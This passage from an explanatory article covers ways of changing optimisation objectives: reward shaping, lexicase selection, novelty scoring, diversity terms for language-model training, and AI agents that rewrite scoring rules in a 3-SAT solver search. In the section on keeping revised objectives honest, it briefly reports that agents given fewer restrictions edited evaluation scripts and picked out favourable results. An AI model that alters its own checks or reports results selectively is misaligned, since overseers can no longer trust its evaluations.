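Suppose the agent starts four squares from the goal, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the potential is minus the number of squares left. A step forward earns an extra reward of $0.9 \times (-3) + 4 = 1.3$, standing still earns 0.4 and a step back earns −0.5, so the agent gets useful feedback at once. Walking straight to the goal earns extra rewards of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which total 4 after discounting. Standing still forever earns 0.4 a step, which also totals 4 after discounting. The two policies therefore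 differ only in the reward at the goal.

An ordinary bonus doesn't cancel out. If every step spent beside the goal earns 0.2, staying there forever is worth 2, so an agent that gets 1 for reaching the goal will never finish. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs in this way, and that even a bonus given only once can change which runs an agent prefers. If runs end, a potential has to be zero in every final state, or the leftover term will reward the agent for ending in particular states. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

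Potential-based shaping helps when the signal is missing, and it can help an optimiser cross a valley if the potential rises along the path through it. It can't correct a wrong ranking or break a tie. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that shaping preserves the order of all policies, not just which one is best.

For the same reason, shaping doesn't help an optimiser that uses only the total reward for each run. It would not have changed the choices made by the evolutionary algorithms in the maze experiments. It also wouldn't help GRPO in its simplest form. If all 16 answers to a question fail, shaping adds the same amount to each answer's reward, so every advantage is still 0. An optimiser benefits only if it uses the rewards for separate steps. *SHAPE* (2026) therefore divides a language model's reasoning into segments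 and credits each segment according to how much it raises an estimated potential.

Another option is to give partial credit for the whole answer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes scoring a model's output by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn it into the target. Failed answers then get different scores, so GRPO can learn from them. But this new ranking of failures could favour near misses that don't lead to a solution, as happened on the Market Split problem.

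Many agents estimate the future reward for each action in each state $s$, and update these estimates after every step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that giving such an agent shaping rewards has the same effect on its learning as raising its initial estimates by $\Phi(s)$, so shaping changes where the search starts but not its target. The proof applies to agents that choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, as nearly all do.

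A bad starting point can still put a solution out of reach. Wiewiora notes that if the initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, a potential based on straight-line distance would draw the agent into the dead ends. The best policy would still rank first, but the agent might no longer find it within the budget.

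### Splitting one score into cases

Most scores are totals: tests passed, or rewards added up over a run. Lexicase selection, which evolutionary algorithms use to choose parents, never adds the parts together. To choose one parent, it does the following:

1. Put the cases in random order.
2. Keep only the candidates with the best score on the first case.
3. Do the same with the next case, and continue until one candidate remains or the cases run out.
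4. If several candidates remain, choose one of them at random.

Lexicase selection shuffles the cases each time it chooses a parent. Suppose design A scores 5, 5 and 5 on three cases and B scores 9, 1 and 1. Selecting by total score always favours A, by 15 to 11. Lexicase chooses B whenever the first case comes up first, which is a third of the time, so B is almost certain to have offspring unless the population is very small. This helps the search cross valleys in the total score, because B may lead to a better design. It doesn't help if every design scores 0 on every case, since the choice is then random.

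A third design, D, scores 8, 4 and 4. Its total of 16 is the highest of the three, but lexicase never chooses it because B beats it on the first case and A beats it on the other two. Lexicase keeps specialists and drops designs that score well overall but are not the best on any single case.

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, used lexicase on problems that usually call for methods that reward variety. One was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit each of the 64 squares once. The score, which is the number of squares the knight visits before it breaks a rule, is deceptive because a tour that misses one square may look nothing like a complete one. Boldi et al. split the board into 4, 16 or 64 regions and counted the squares visited in each. With 16 or 64 regions, lexicase found longer tours than MAP-Elites did with the same number of evaluations.

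The other deceptive problem was a maze like Lehman and Stanley's, where a robot earned a reward at each step for moving closer to the goal. Boldi and colleagues added up the rewards separately for each region of the maze. Suppose one robot gains 6 in the first region by driving into a dead end, while another loses 2 there by moving away from the goal and then gains 3 in the second region. Their totals are 6 and 1, but lexicase selection chooses the second robot whenever it compares them on the second region first. The search never solved the maze using the single total, but it did using the separate scores, and faster than MAP-Elites.

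This score doesn't reward novelty, and the individual rewards are the same misleading ones as before, so adding them up was a large part of the problem. Splitting the score by region gives the search information about where the robot went, as novelty search does, but splitting it by time worked about as well on this maze. On a version of the maze where the aim was to reach as many places as possible, success depended much more on how the researchers split the score. The results are averages over only ten runs, on a small set of tasks.

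### Adding novelty to the score

Designers can also keep the original score and add a reward for novelty. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2017) shows how this can lose the stepping stones it should protect. In the paper's example, one design must be removed from a population of four. The algorithm calculates each design's novelty from its two nearest neighbours, rescales score and novelty to run from 0 to 1, and adds them.

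| Design | Behaviour | Score | Sum | Sum if S moves to 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Q | 10 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 11 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| S | 21 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With S in its original position, the algorithm removes R, which is sensible because R is nearly a copy of Q. But if S moves one unit further out, the algorithm instead removes P, the only design at its end of the range, even though neither P nor its neighbours have changed. The move makes R slightly more novel and raises the highest novelty in the population, against which the algorithm measures P. Two other popular ways of combining score and novelty have the same flaw.

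Meyerson and Miikkulainen's remedy is to compare designs in pairs. One design beats another only if its lead in score is at least as large as the distance between their behaviours. An unbeaten design therefore stays unbeaten when another design moves further from it in behaviour. An algorithm based on this rule did better than existing methods on problems with useful stepping stones.

### Rewarding a spread of correct answers

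RLVR gives every correct answer the same reward, and training then tends to concentrate on a few of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, try to prevent this by adding a term for how the model divides its probability among answers. For a group of $G$ sampled answers with rewards $r_i$, the target share of answer $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

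where a smaller $\alpha$ favours high rewards more strongly. The model's own share, $q_i$, comes from the same formula with $r_i/\alpha$ replaced by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(p_i - q_i)^2$$

where $L_{\text{GRPO}}$ is the usual GRPO loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. If two of four answers are correct and $\alpha$ is 1, each correct answer has a target of 37% and each wrong one 13%. A model that strongly prefers one of the correct answers pays a penalty until it gives the other a similar share.

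This change breaks ties in favour of variety. It can't supply a missing signal, because only sampled answers have a target. It also gives wrong answers a positive target, which the GRPO part of the loss has to counteract. Because $q_i$ uses an average per token, it controls the real probabilities only loosely. If two answers of 100 and 200 tokens both have an average log-probability of −0.1 per token, their shares are equal, but the model is about 22,000 times as likely to write the short one.

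Li and colleagues tested the method on ten hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. The quality ratio compares each solution with one from a conventional program, and an invalid solution counts as zero.

| Test | GRPO | With the new term |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation problems in text, quality ratio | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Optimisation problems in pictures, quality ratio | 38.4% | 43.1% |
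| Six sets of maths problems, accuracy | 42.5% | 44.5% |
| Seven other visual reasoning tests, accuracy | 36.8% | 37.1% |

The paper reports a gain of 2.3 points over the untrained model on the last row, where the untrained model scored 34.8%. Either kind of training produced almost all of that gain. On the picture problems, the new term alone scored 38.5%, no better than GRPO alone, so the improvement depends on combining the two.

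These figures measure quality and are only indirect evidence of variety. In the optimisation problems, better routes earned higher rewards, so the solutions weren't equally rewarded. The trained model's outputs were also less random than those of the model trained with GRPO. Li and colleagues interpret this as confident reasoning within a varied set of approaches, but the lower randomness makes it harder to be sure that the extra variety explains the gains.

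### Letting AI agents write the objective

Potentials, cases and target shares largely preserve the designer's idea of a good result. If the proxy ranks good designs too low, someone has to write a better proxy. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) gave this job to AI agents.

The researchers wanted to design a program that solves large 3-SAT problems quickly. In a 3-SAT problem, many yes-or-no variables must be set so that every condition in a long list holds, and each condition involves three variables. Testing on large problems takes a lot of computing time, and a program that is fast with 100 variables may be far too slow with 1,000, so the researchers needed a proxy.

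Four agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, divided the work. A planner chose directions, a designer wrote the programs, an objective agent wrote scoring rules, and a meta-agent reviewed those rules. The objective agent received the research goal, the meta-agent's advice, the original rule's code, the existing rules and recent test results. It returned a short program that turned a design's test results into one number. It could see but not change the schedule of test sizes and time limits.

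The search didn't simply replace each rule with the next. Every rule ranked every design, and the system took a weighted average of the ranks. A rule's weight was proportional to

$$\max(\tilde\tau, 0) \times 0.9^{\text{age}}$$

where age is the number of rounds since the rule was written. The number $\tilde\tau$ is its median agreement with the other rules, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The meta-agent could then raise or lower the weights.

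The original rule, written by a person, fitted a curve to results on small problems and extended it to 2,000 variables. Later rules gave more credit for large problems that a program had solved, and for solving them well within the time limit. One design was tested only up to 320 variables, but its results fitted a curve almost perfectly, so the original rule ranked it second of 414. Design 340 had solved problems with 1,810 variables, but the same rule ranked it sixth. The combined ranking put design 340 first and the other design 172nd.

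On new problems with 1,810 variables, design 340 needed about 125,000 steps, compared with 3.1 million for a carefully tuned version of the agents' starting program. With 2,560 variables, it was more than 38 times as fast. But these results don't show that revising the objective caused the speedup. To test that, Zhang and colleagues ran the same search with different objectives and recorded the largest problem size that each could mostly solve, which was 453 at the start of every search.

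| Objective | After 56 new designs | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Revised by the agents | 905 | 1,280 |
| Revised, without the meta-agent | 905 | 905 |
| Original rule, first run | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Original rule, second run | 640 | 640 |
| One model-written rule, never revised | 905 | 905 |
| Share solved at 320 variables | 453 | 453 |
| Average of the logarithms, two runs | 453 | 453 |

(The last three objectives had only about 60 designs in total, and the others had 166.)

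The best result came from a scoring rule that never changed, and that run also produced the fastest program. The same rule did badly in its second run, so luck matters a great deal, and one or two runs of each kind are too few to show which approach is better. The clearest failures came from poor fixed rules. One scored programs by the share of 320-variable problems they solved, which soon gave every competent program the same score. Revising the rule may therefore be most useful as protection against a bad first choice.

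### What keeps a revised objective honest

The rules can agree with each other and still be wrong about the true outcome. If most of them share a mistake, the weighting strengthens it and suppresses a rule that gets it right. One group of 23 similar rules held 74% of the weight, and 90% after the meta-agent's adjustments. Shared mistakes are likely because the same model wrote nearly all the rules.

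The fixed parts of the system connected the proxy objective to the intended goal. A program can check whether a 3-SAT solution is correct, people wrote the research goal, and the agents couldn't edit the tests. In preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, agents changed the evaluation scripts and picked out favourable results.

Even these safeguards covered only the kind of problem used in the tests, where a particular method had been used to hide a solution in each problem. On hard problems with 640 variables made without a hidden solution, design 340 took about 124,000 steps, compared with 71,000 for the tuned original. Revising the scoring rule could not have revealed this, because every version used results from the same kind of problem.

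Reward shaping offers a stronger guarantee but has a narrower use. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses an AI model to supply the potential function and improve it during training. The original reward stays in place, so even a bad potential function can't change which policies are best. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions that this protection disappears when a generated reward replaces the original one. Of the two methods, only replacement can correct a wrong ranking of policies, so a designer who needs that correction has to give up the guarantee.

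### The no-free-lunch theorem

Each of these changes can make some designs harder to find, so it may not be an improvement overall. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if one search does better than another on some objectives, it does worse on others. Every search performs equally well when averaged over all possible objectives, not counting repeat tries of the same design.

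With three designs that each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible objectives. Suppose a search can try two designs. The first scores 1 under four of the eight objectives. Under the other four, whichever design the search tries next scores 1 in two. Every search therefore finds a design that scores 1 under six of the eight objectives, however it uses the first result.

The theorem is about searches, but similar counting applies to proxies. If all eight patterns were equally likely to be the true outcome, the top-scoring design on any proxy would be good in four of them, so changing the proxy could not improve the odds.

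The usual objection is that real problems aren't drawn evenly from all possible objectives. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways to score every 20-bit string as 0 or 1, and programs of up to 1,000 bits can describe fewer than $2^{1{,}001}$ of them. Almost all the others are lists of scores with no pattern, which nobody would need to optimise. Machine Learning Mastery's *No Free Lunch Theorem for Machine Learning* adds that someone who knew nothing about an objective would have no basis for choosing a search method.

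So changing the objective can do more than move the blind spot. Under the theorem, a search that improves on some objectives must do worse on others, but those others may all be patternless. Novelty search, for example, easily beat the distance score on Lehman and Stanley's hard maze and did no worse when they opened the outer walls.

A change to the objective helps only if it fits the problem, so anyone who recommends one should explain which problems it fits. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, suggest that many papers would never appear if their authors had to explain how they got around the no-free-lunch theorem. Lexicase selection relies on the assumption that being best at one part of a task leads towards a solution, which fails when the all-rounder D is the better parent.

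A designer who isn't sure whether an assumption holds can split the budget between the old objective and the new one, then compare the two results on the true outcome. The split loses only the designs that either search would have needed more than half the budget to find.
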